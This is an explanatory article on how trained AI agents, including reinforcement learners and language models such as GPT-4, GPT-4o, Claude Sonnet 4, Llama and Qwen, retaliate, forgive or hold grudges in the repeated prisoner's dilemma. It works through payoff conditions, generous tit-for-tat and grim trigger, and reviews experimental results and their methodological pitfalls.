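# Retaliation, forgiveness and grudges in trained AI agents

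## What retaliation, forgiveness and a grudge are in a repeated game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each of many rounds whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice for that round. Defecting earns more in any single round, but two players who both cooperate earn more than two who both defect. Biologists and economists use the game as a simple model of cooperation between parties who could gain by cheating each other. Trained AI agents now play it too. Some are reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error which moves earn the most. Others are language models, which read a description of the game and answer with a move. Agents of both kinds often defect against a partner who has defected against them, but they differ a good deal in what they do once the partner cooperates again.

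GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, is a plain case. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described the game to it under neutral labels, told it what each side had done in the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible previous round. GPT-4o cooperated all 50 times in an opening round and all 50 times after mutual cooperation. After a round in which it had cooperated and the partner had defected, it cooperated 0 times out of 50. It also cooperated 0 times after every other kind of round. String those answers together and a single defection by the partner ends cooperation for good, because from then on every previous round contains a defection by GPT-4o, and its answer to such a round is always to defect again. (The "for good" is an inference from single answers. When Pal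 and colleagues let the models play real ten-round games against each other, nobody defected before the last round, so nothing set the rule off.)

Retaliation means defecting because the partner defected. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after the partner has defected. A grudge-like response is defection that continues after the partner has returned to cooperation. The term "grudge-like" describes only the agent's moves and doesn't imply feelings. Retaliation is not in itself a fault in an agent, but it needs to be judged by how long it lasts and what it achieves in that time. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* recounts that the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran the first computer tournaments of the game, included both retaliation and forgiveness among the properties of the strategies that did well.

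### The game and its payoffs

A player who defects against a cooperator gets a payoff of T, and the cooperator gets S. Mutual cooperation gives each player R, and mutual defection gives each player P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most work adds the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The most common values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*.

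With these payoffs, a player in a single round always does better by defecting, earning 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Repetition can change this because a player's move can affect what the partner does in later rounds. The weight of those rounds depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. A game lasts ten rounds on average at δ = 0.9 and only two at δ = 0.5. A payoff k rounds ahead arrives with probability δᵏ, so unbroken mutual cooperation has an expected total of R/(1−δ), or 30 points at δ = 0.9. The uncertain ending matters because if both players knew which round was last, neither could lose anything later by defecting in it. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier round, back to the first.

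### Five rules written as probabilities

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It is fully defined by five numbers, which are the probability of cooperating in the first round and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. The table follows the list in Pal and colleagues. C means cooperation and D means defection, with the agent's own move first, so CD means the agent cooperated and its partner defected.

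| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that it cooperates after a defection with some small probability q. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger's row exactly. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and switches after a bad one. Forgiver defects once after a partner exploits it, then tries cooperating again, even if the partner has meanwhile defected a second time. The name comes from *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky,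 Reiter and colleagues, 2013).

All five rules start by cooperating and continue for as long as the partner does. Four of them always defect right after the partner exploits them, so the column for that response, which people tend to look at first, hardly distinguishes the rules. They differ more clearly in the last two columns.

Suppose a partner defects once and then cooperates in every later round. Tit-for-tat and Forgiver each defect once and then return to cooperation. Grim trigger never returns to cooperation, and neither does win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift switches to defection after the bad round, earns 5 because the partner is now cooperating, counts that as a win and keeps defecting. A tester who uses only this kind of partner therefore cannot tell it from grim trigger. The two rules behave differently only if the partner defects while they are defecting, because mutual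 defection makes win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation while grim trigger keeps defecting.

Memory-one rules can't count, so none of them can implement "defect for three rounds and then stop" or "forgive only the first defection".

### How long a punishment must last to deter

A rule deters defection if the other player earns most against it by always cooperating. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call a rule a partner strategy if it never defects first and can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing only their own rule.

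Take grim trigger. A partner who always cooperates with it earns R/(1−δ). A partner who defects gets T once and then P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P),

which is 2/4 = 0.5 with the usual payoffs. At δ = 0.9 the comparison is 30 points against 14, and nobody sensible would defect. At δ = 0.4 it is 5 against about 5.7, and the worst punishment available fails to deter, simply because the game will probably end before much of it has arrived.

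Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for one round. The partner defects and gets T, both sides then defect and get P, and after that both cooperate again. The punishment deters defection only if the payoff over those two rounds, T + δP, is below the payoff from cooperating, R + δR. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this requires 5 + δ < 3 + 3δ, or δ > 1, which is impossible. The defector gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in the second, but the game may end before the second round. The partner can also repeat this indefinitely, collecting 5, 1, 5, 1, which averages 3, the same as cooperating, with the larger payoff always first. If T is lowered to 4, the condition becomes 4 + δ < 3 + 3δ, which holds for every δ above 0.5. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, derive the general thresholds above which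 each rule is the best reply to itself, (T−R)/(T−P) for grim trigger and (T−R)/(R−P) for win-stay, lose-shift.

Forgiver has the same weakness, since a partner who always defects against it also collects 5, 1, 5, 1. Pal and colleagues find that, because of this, Forgiver is a Nash equilibrium only if the game has no chance of ending.

The offender loses R−P = 2 in each round of mutual defection, the same amount it gained by defecting, so a punishment of k rounds deters when δ + δ² + … + δᵏ is at least 1. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, three if it is at least about 0.54, and four if it is at least about 0.52. An endless punishment deters if δ is at least 0.5. With these payoffs, a punishment of three or four rounds therefore deters over almost the same range of δ as an endless one.

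Tit-for-tat's punishment also lasts one round if the partner returns to cooperation immediately. But the partner has to cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, and so gets S instead of P. The partner loses 3 points relative to mutual cooperation, where a round of mutual defection would lose them 2. One round of punishment can therefore deter defection if the offender cooperates during it, and the condition is T + δS ≤ R + δR, which gives δ ≥ 2/3.

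### What punishment costs when a move goes wrong

So far, a punishment that works lowers nobody's payoff, because nobody ever triggers it. But real agents make mistakes. An agent may defect by accident, or its partner may misread a cooperative move as a defection, and under the rule the partner then punishes an agent that never meant to cheat.

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other defects in the next round while the first returns to cooperating. They then keep alternating, so each gets 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 they earned when both cooperated. Only another mistake ends this pattern, and it is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Over a very long match with rare mistakes, they spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection, for an average of 2.25.

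Two grim players fare worse. After one slip both defect for the rest of the game and earn 1 point a round. (The memory-one version has a tiny loophole: if both players cooperate by accident in the same round, the row for CC applies and they start afresh. Grim trigger proper, which remembers everything, has none.)

Win-stay, lose-shift deters defection poorly but recovers quickly from an accidental one. When both players use it, a slip leads to one round of mutual defection. Both count that round as a loss and switch, which restores cooperation. Switching back to cooperation after mutual defection also makes the strategy easy to exploit.

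Zagorsky and colleagues report that two Forgivers recover from an accidental defection within three rounds, but they studied a game in which the players take turns to move. When the players move simultaneously, two Forgivers don't recover without another accidental defection. The player who defected by accident cooperates next while the other defects, then the roles reverse, and the pair keeps alternating as two tit-for-tat players would. Unlike tit-for-tat players, two Forgivers return to cooperation within two rounds of any second accidental defection, whichever player makes it. When accidental defections are rare, their long-run average payoff is 2.75, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

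Zagorsky and colleagues computed the payoffs between 26 simple rules for the turn-taking game when moves sometimes go wrong. In their main example, two unconditional cooperators earned 190 points each per match, two Forgivers 174.8, two tit-for-tat players 104.5, and two players using grim trigger, which never forgives, 28.1. They then let successful rules spread through a population, from many random starting mixtures. Forgiver did better when the gain from receiving cooperation was larger relative to the loss from giving it. When the gain was three times the loss, 77% of the starting mixtures led to a mixed population dominated by Forgiver and 18% led to grim trigger. When the gain was only twice the loss, grim trigger won from 52% and Forgiver from 33%.

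Generous tit-for-tat tries to keep the deterrence and lose the endless alternation. How generous can it afford to be? Assume a game so long that δ is practically 1. A partner who defects once and then returns gains T−R, and with probability 1−q loses R−S in the following round. This does not pay as long as q is at most 1−(T−R)/(R−S), which is 1/3. A partner who defects every time gets T in a fraction q of the rounds and P in the rest, and that stays no higher than R as long as q is at most (R−P)/(T−P), which is 1/2. The rule has to withstand both partners, so the highest safe forgiveness rate is the smaller of the two:

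q = min{1−(T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P)} = 1/3.

At that rate, two such players who have fallen into alternation have a one-in-three chance of escaping in each round, so they take three rounds on average. The ceiling is lower in shorter games. It falls to about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and to zero at δ = 2/3, where even plain tit-for-tat only just deters defection.

Ethan Akin's *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) gives the more general result behind this. It calls a memory-one rule generous if it has some chance of cooperating after each of the two outcomes in which the partner defected. Akin considers rules that keep cooperating after mutual cooperation and never let a partner earn more than R. Two generous rules of this type always return to mutual cooperation, wherever they start. One generous player is enough if the other's rule has some chance of cooperating after at least one of the two outcomes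 in which it defected. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both meet that condition. Grim trigger never cooperates after it has defected, so the other player cannot restore mutual cooperation by being generous.

### How an agent comes to choose a move

A reinforcement learner does not start with any of these rules. In Q-learning, the standard textbook method, the agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and each move a. If it sees only the previous round, that makes four situations and two moves, eight numbers in all. Each number estimates the total future payoff from making that move in that situation and playing as well as possible afterwards. After every round the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

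Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new situation and the maximum runs over the two moves a′ available in it. The learning rate η sets how far each correction goes, and the discount factor γ sets how much the future counts, as δ does. The agent usually makes the move with the higher number, but with a small probability ε it picks at random to keep exploring. Usui and Ueda work out what the numbers should be for T = 6, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.9. Against a partner that plays grim trigger, the value after mutual cooperation should be 40 for cooperating and 15 for defecting. Against win-stay, lose-shift the two values are 40 and 39.3, so defection is only slightly deterred. The table has no entry for punishment or trust. The agent retaliates if the number for defection is higher after CD, and if a tester then switches learning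 off, the table stops changing and becomes a frozen policy.

A language model instead chooses its move by answering a written question. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a set-up in which a program writes out the payoffs as sentences, adds the record of the rounds so far and asks which option the model chooses. The model answers with a single token, a letter that stands for one of the moves. With the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero, it gives its most probable answer. The program then adds both players' moves to the record and sends the whole text again. The model's weights do not change during the game, so it can learn about its partner only from that text. How it responds to the text comes from earlier training on a vast body of writing, which includes a good deal of game theory. Some models also write out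 a chain of thought before they answer, while others have to answer at once. Pal and colleagues asked for the letter alone, though they ran GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to high. The peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once.

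### Three explanations for the same retaliation

Agents may have quite different reasons for defecting after a defection, and we can't tell which reason an agent has from its moves in one game.

The retaliation may be a disposition, a response rule that training has fixed and that stays the same when the payoffs, the visible history or the reasoning change. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 comes close to this in the experiments of Pal and colleagues. It played Forgiver when the prompt included only the information that the game had several rounds. It also played Forgiver 50 times out of 50 in every situation, whether the stopping probability in the prompt was 1% or 50%, even though at 50% the average game lasts two rounds and Forgiver is easy to exploit.

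It may instead be an in-context calculation, meaning that the model works out its response from the payoffs and history in the prompt, and the response changes when they do. GPT-5 looks more like this. As the stopping probability rose from 1% to 50%, its cooperation after it had exploited the partner fell from 43 times in 50 to 9, and its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 50 to 32. A correct calculation would reduce cooperation in this way, because returning to it is worth less when the game is likely to end sooner. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also cooperated less as the expected game grew shorter. If the two models were calculating, they did it incorrectly, because neither one's rule was a Nash equilibrium when the game had any chance of stopping. All five models in the study defected every time right after the partner had exploited them, at every stopping probability, so only the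 return to cooperation varied.

The behaviour may also be a by-product of training that only looks like punishment. Usui and Ueda found an example when they trained a Q-learner against a fixed partner that played grim trigger, with the payoffs given above and γ = 0.2. At that setting the future counts for so little that the best reply is always to defect, but the learner ended up playing grim trigger. This happened because it had too little experience of defecting after mutual cooperation. While it cooperated, it repeatedly updated the value of cooperating, which settled near 5. But the first time it defected, the partner stopped cooperating for good, so the situation "both cooperated last round" never returned. The learner therefore updated the value of defecting in that situation only once, from 0 to about 1.2 at a learning rate of 0.2, when the true value was 6.25. Usui and Ueda then had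 the partner make the wrong move 1% of the time, which allowed mutual cooperation to recur, and the same learner with the same γ learned to always defect.

With its learning switched off, the first of those two learners would cooperate until its partner defected and then never cooperate again. But it had learned to defect in the other three situations only because its training partner had stopped cooperating by then, and defection is the best reply to someone who always defects. The training partner followed a fixed rule, so it could not have learned anything from the learner's defections.

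GPT-4o does not clearly fit any of these headings. Its grim answers came from a prompt that mentioned "several rounds". When Pal and colleagues added a sentence giving a stopping probability of 1%, it cooperated after mutual defection 17 times in 50, up from zero. A fixed rule should have produced the same answers with or without that sentence. But at stopping probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%, the counts were 17, 30 and 13, and it is hard to think of a calculation that would produce that sequence.

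## Testing how an agent reacts to a single defection

The most direct way to test how an agent reacts to a defection is to play it against a partner whose moves are scripted before the game. The partner cooperates for a few rounds, defects once, and then cooperates for the rest of the game, whatever the agent does. The tester first switches off learning if the agent is a reinforcement learner, or starts each game with an empty record if it is a language model. The tester then notes whether the agent defects in reply, after how many rounds, how long it keeps defecting once the partner is cooperating again, and whether it goes back to cooperating before the game ends.

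Besides the single-defection game, the tester needs a game against a partner who never defects. If the partner defects in round 6 of the first game and the agent defects from round 7 to round 20, the cause could be a grudge, but an agent that starts exploiting every partner in round 7 would make the same moves. A game against a partner who always defects is also useful because it distinguishes grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates every other round against such a partner.

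### GPT-4 and the partner who defected once

Akata and colleagues ran all three games in 2023 on GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, and added Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 for the journal version. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. The prompt gave the game's length as ten rounds and labelled the two moves F and J. The scripted partner defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine.

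Akata and colleagues give defection rates for every pairing, which come to the following numbers of defections in ten rounds.

| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects once | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 2's defections can't count as retaliation, because it defected nine times against a partner who had done nothing to it. In the middle column alone, it looks almost as unforgiving as GPT-4. Text-davinci-003 is hard to call forgiving, because it exploited the constant cooperator in nine rounds out of ten. It defected only once against the partner who defected once, and its score shows that it did so after round 1, which fits a single act of retaliation followed by forgiveness. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected.

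GPT-4 is the only one of the five that cooperated throughout with a cooperative partner and stopped cooperating for good after a partner defected once. Its nine defections against the constant defector also rule out win-stay, lose-shift, which would have defected five times.

With these payoffs, the grudge did not lower GPT-4's score. The table compares what GPT-4 did with two more forgiving responses to the same partner.

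| GPT-4's moves after round 1 | GPT-4's points | Partner's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects to the end (what it did) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Cooperates at once | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4's grudge earned it 16 more points than retaliating once and then forgiving would have, and left its partner with 64 fewer. The grudge worked because the scripted partner kept cooperating however often GPT-4 defected, which few real partners would do. A tit-for-tat partner that defected by accident in round 1 would cooperate in round 2, copying GPT-4's opening move, and then defect from round 3 onwards. Against that partner, the grudge would earn GPT-4 50 points, while continuing to cooperate would earn it 72. Retaliating once after each defection would also earn 50, because the two players would take turns defecting.

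To check whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that its partner had become cooperative, Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 used this information to exploit the partner, defecting in all ten rounds, including the first, for a total of 95 points.

Telling GPT-4 in the prompt that the other player can sometimes make mistakes had the opposite effect. It started cooperating again in round 3, after a single round of retaliation. If it kept cooperating to the end, it finished with 74 points, 16 fewer than when it held a grudge. The idea for the test came from experiments with people, who also forgive more readily when told that the other side's moves can go wrong.

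Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own. This worked well in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. GPT-4 had chosen its own favourite in every round, but it began to take turns when it made a prediction first. The evidence is weaker for the prisoner's dilemma, where they report the effect only for games against people. In those games, 195 participants played ten rounds against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common with it (a regression coefficient of 0.24, p = 0.01), but the participants' scores did not differ measurably. Because people can defect whenever they like, and more than once, this result doesn't show whether a prediction would shorten GPT-4's response to a single defection.

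### Does the known ending excuse the grudge?

Akata and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to calling GPT-4 unforgiving. Both players knew that the game had ten rounds, and when players know which round is last, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. On this view, GPT-4's only error was to cooperate in round 1.

The objection justifies GPT-4's score, because after round 1 GPT-4 earned the most it could against that partner, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 played as it did. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 should have defected against a partner who always cooperates, which would have earned it 100 points. Instead it cooperated for all ten rounds and earned 80. It cooperated even in round 10, when it had no future cooperation to protect. In further experiments, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when they varied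 the probability that the game would continue, though people usually cooperate more when they expect further rounds.

The effect of the sentence about mistakes supports the same conclusion. In a game of known length, defection remains the equilibrium whether or not the other player sometimes makes mistakes, so a model following the equilibrium should have ignored the sentence. GPT-4 appears to have followed a rule close to grim trigger, which happened to match the equilibrium once the partner had defected.

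A tester can avoid the dispute by giving a continuation probability, δ, instead of a number of rounds. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least (10−8)/(10−5) = 0.4. At δ = 0.9, an agent may therefore gain a lot by returning to cooperation, depending on how its partner responds. Against a partner scripted to always cooperate, endless defection earns the most at any δ. But the agent doesn't know about the script, so its moves still show how it treats a partner who might respond. Grim play doesn't require a known ending, since GPT-4o gave its grim answers without one.

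### Wording, history and timing

The names of the moves matter because language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, named the game in their prompt and asked the model to choose between cooperating and defecting. A model could answer such a prompt by repeating what textbooks recommend. Labelling the moves with letters such as F and J makes that less likely, although a model may still recognise the payoffs.

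Akata and colleagues varied the letters, the order of the options and the unit of payment (points, dollars or coins). Mutual cooperation with the partner who defected once stayed at or below 10% in all but two combinations. Both exceptions used coins, and it is not obvious why coins would make a model more forgiving. The result also held with cover stories, explicit goals and longer games.

The order in which the prompt lists the options needs particular care with small models. Akata and colleagues dropped several of them, including the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, because they chose the first option more than 95% of the time. Such a model would seem forgiving if the prompt listed cooperation first and would seem to hold a grudge if it listed defection first. Swapping the order between games reveals this bias.

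It also helps to check that the model understands the game. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, quizzed their models during play on the rules, what each player had done in a given round, and the running totals. Llama 2 was poor at the totals until they were added to the prompt, after which nearly all its answers were right.

The amount of history in the prompt can make an agent look forgiving when it isn't. When Fontana and colleagues played Llama 2 against a constant defector and showed it every past round, it began defecting within about ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperation, reaching full cooperation after round 50. When they showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. But a short window causes a different problem in a test with a single defection. If the partner defects in round 6 and the prompt shows ten rounds, the defection is no longer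 visible by round 17. An agent that returns to cooperation then may be doing so only because it can no longer see the defection.

The round in which the partner defects also matters. In Akata and colleagues' experiment, the partner defected in round 1, before GPT-4 had any evidence that it was dealing with a cooperator. A defection after five cooperative rounds looks more like a slip, and an agent might reasonably treat it differently. A defection close to a known final round is a poor test, because some agents start defecting then anyway. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, saw this in a different kind of ten-round game, where a previously cooperative agent began to take advantage of its partner in round 9 without provocation.

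### Partners who defect at a steady rate

Fontana and colleagues used a partner that cooperated with a fixed probability in each round, regardless of what the model did, rather than one that defected once. They varied that probability from 0 to 1 and tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 (both with 70 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5. They ran 100 games of 100 rounds at each probability.

A steady rate of defection is a hard test for an unforgiving rule because any round could trigger permanent retaliation. Against a partner who defects 10% of the time, grim trigger stops cooperating after ten rounds on average, so it cooperates in about 10% of 100 rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates about 90% of the time with the same partner.

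Llama 3 played much closer to grim trigger. It cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every partner who defected at all, and in nearly all rounds with a partner who never defected. Fontana and colleagues compared its moves with a list of standard strategies, and grim trigger fitted best at every rate of defection.

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also resembled grim trigger against hostile partners, but once the partner's defection rate fell below about 30%, they forgave most defections and rarely retaliated. Llama 2 made this shift abruptly and GPT-3.5 more gradually. At low defection rates, unconditional cooperation was the best-fitting strategy for both models.

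Axelrod's tournaments rewarded tit-for-tat, which retaliates before it forgives, whereas these models mostly don't retaliate at all. Fontana and colleagues scored each model on whether it avoided defecting first, whether it retaliated and whether it forgave, and none of the three models did all three at any setting. A partner could have defected against Llama 2 in one round out of five and lost little by it.

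Fontana and colleagues' results show that unforgiving play was not common to all the language models of the time. They don't show whether GPT-4 would have become more forgiving over 100 rounds, because GPT-4 was not among the models tested. They also show how much the set-up matters. Both teams tested the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In Akata and colleagues' games it never defected in ten rounds against a constant defector, but in Fontana and colleagues' games it was defecting consistently after five to ten rounds against the same kind of partner. The two teams used different prompts and payoffs, and Fontana and colleagues set the temperature at 0.7 instead of zero, so the model's answers varied at random. Any of these differences might explain the result.

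### Whether newer models are still unforgiving

Some trained agents seem to forgive a defection and others don't, though the evidence comes from tests that differ a good deal from the original one. In Pal and colleagues' results, GPT-4o answered like grim trigger and Claude Sonnet 4 like Forgiver. Three further studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how models react to a partner who turns hostile, exploits them or makes amends, but none repeats the game with a partner who defects only once.

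Singh and colleagues had the partner change strategy permanently in the middle of a game. They used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and either 50 rounds or a 5% chance of stopping after each round. When a cooperative partner switched to defection, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. This recovery was not forgiveness, because the partner had not returned to cooperation. Their figure also includes a switch from defection to cooperation, which comes much closer to testing forgiveness, but they don't discuss the result.

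Another problem is that their measure of forgiveness doesn't distinguish tit-for-tat, which forgives, from grim trigger, which never does. The measure is the share of the partner's defections that the player answers with cooperation in the next round, and both strategies score zero because they always defect in that round.

Most of this study's findings are weak evidence. Singh and colleagues do not name the models they tested, and they compared them with only ten people. The abstract says the models match or beat people at adapting to a switch, but the introduction says they are worse. In the results, the models took 3.7 rounds to adapt and the people took 5.4. The payoffs are also inconsistent with the cooperation rate. After a switch, the models reportedly cooperated 66.8% of the time and earned 4.01 points a round. Even if the partner had cooperated in every round, the models could have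 averaged at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66 points.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared how five small open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, treat generous and extortionate partners. Three were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model played 50 games against each of four partners, and every game had exactly 30 rounds with the standard payoffs.

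The partners follow memory-one rules. The strongly extortionate partner opens with defection and never cooperates after a round in which the model defected. After a round in which the model cooperated, it cooperates 69% of the time if it also cooperated in that round and 54% of the time if it defected. The strongly generous partner opens with cooperation and always cooperates after the model has cooperated. After the model defects, it still cooperates 18% or 36% of the time, depending on its own last move.

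Jung and colleagues measure each model's retaliation as its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after the partner has exploited it. They also report each model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones.

| Model | Kind | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
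| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen retaliated almost every time, whereas Llama 3.1 cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Llama 3.1's behavior was very different from the grim play that Fontana and colleagues found in the larger Llama 3.

Jung and colleagues treat Llama's response as a weakness because it leaves the model open to exploitation. It does, but retaliating against the strongly extortionate partner lowers the model's score. A model that always cooperates with this partner gets cooperation back in about 64% of rounds and earns about 1.9 points a round in the long run, while the partner earns about 3.7. A model that defects steadily ends up in mutual defection and earns 1. The reasoning models' games with extortionate partners clustered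 near that outcome. Like the partner in Akata and colleagues' test, these partners follow fixed rules that no punishment can change. Because of the partner's script, holding a grudge raised a model's score in that test but lowers it here, so a model's score in such games is a poor guide to whether its retaliation was sensible.

Some of Qwen's defections may not have been retaliation. In its chain of thought, it sometimes assumed that the partner would cooperate with a fixed probability p, calculated that cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, and chose to defect. This calculation favours defection whoever the partner is, because it ignores any effect on the partner's later moves. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones rose from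 0.53 to 0.80, mostly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. Its drop in cooperation after being exploited stayed at about 0.9. The reminder had little effect on Llama.

These results don't show whether Qwen forgives. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both produce a drop of 1 after being exploited, and the generous partner never defects first, so steady cooperation with it requires no forgiveness.

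The test closest to the original is by Yao and colleagues, who staged a betrayal and then a conciliatory move. They used Google's Gemini Pro and cite the documentation of version 3.1, from February 2026, which makes it the newest model in any of these studies. In their Cournot game, two producers each choose a quantity, and the price falls as total output rises. A producer who makes x₁ units while the other makes x₂ earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). If both cooperate by holding back to 3.75 units, they earn about 28.1 each, and if both compete at the equilibrium quantity of 5, they earn 25 each.

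Two Gemini agents had each settled at an output of 3.75 units by round 5. In round 6, Yao and colleagues forced one of them to produce 5.625, the most profitable response to a partner producing 3.75. The other agent retaliated by raising its output to 5. In round 7, the researchers cut the offender's output to 2.5, well below its cooperative share, and the other agent went back to 3.75. It would have produced 6.25 if it had been trying to exploit a partner that kept producing 2.5, so this was a real return to cooperation.

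Yao and colleagues explain the episode with a formula in which the agent values its own profit, plus θ times its partner's profit, minus a penalty for unequal output with weight γ. They conclude that the betrayal reduced θ to 0 and raised γ to 1, meaning that the agent stopped caring about its partner's profit and began to punish inequality. But the agent's output in a round gives only one equation for two unknowns. With outputs of 5 and 5.625, both θ = 0, γ = 1 and θ = 0.1, γ = 1.9 satisfy it. An agent that expected competition from then on, but had no wish to punish, would also produce 5 units.

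Gemini quickly returned to cooperation and GPT-4 did not, but the offender in this game offered more than GPT-4's partner had. GPT-4's partner only resumed cooperating, whereas this offender took a loss that left the other agent better off than under normal cooperation. Yao and colleagues also illustrate the episode with a single run, though they say that other models with long context windows behave similarly in their games. The prompt may also have mattered. Their example prompt for cooperative play, written for a different game, instructs the agent to match a partner who cooperates and to punish one who exploits it. If the agent in the Cournot game had similar instructions, it was following them when it retaliated and forgave.

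## Reconstructing the agent's rule from its choices

A single game shows how an agent responds only to the situations that arise in it. In the ten-round games that Pal and colleagues ran between language models, both sides cooperated in every round before the last. Those games therefore showed what each model does at the start and after mutual cooperation, but not whether it forgives. A memory-one rule without randomness specifies whether to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so there are 32 such rules. Eight of them cooperate both at the start and after mutual cooperation, including grim trigger, tit-for-tat, Forgiver and unconditional cooperation.

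Provoking the agent reveals more of its rule, but not all of it. If the partner defects once and then cooperates, an agent that retaliates still never faces mutual defection, so the tester can't tell tit-for-tat from Forgiver, or grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift. A second game against a partner that always defects distinguishes both pairs if the rule has no randomness. If the agent randomises, the tester needs to observe it many times in each situation, and some situations rarely occur. For example, an agent that never defects first may play hundreds of games without once exploiting a cooperative partner.

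Language models offer a shortcut. A model knows the past only from its prompt, so the tester can write in any previous round and ask for the next move. (With a frozen reinforcement learner, the tester can set the state by hand.)

### Fifty answers to each of five questions

Pal and colleagues did this with five models. Their prompt called the two moves L and R, called the partner "another agent" and never mentioned a dilemma, cooperation or defection. It gave the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, described the final reward as the total number of points, and reported each side's move and payoff from the previous round. The model had to answer with one letter and no explanation. They asked 50 times about the opening round and 50 times about each of the four possible previous rounds. They set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5, for which they set the reasoning effort instead.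 The table gives the number of times each model cooperated, with its own previous move first.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift, with randomness |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
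| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

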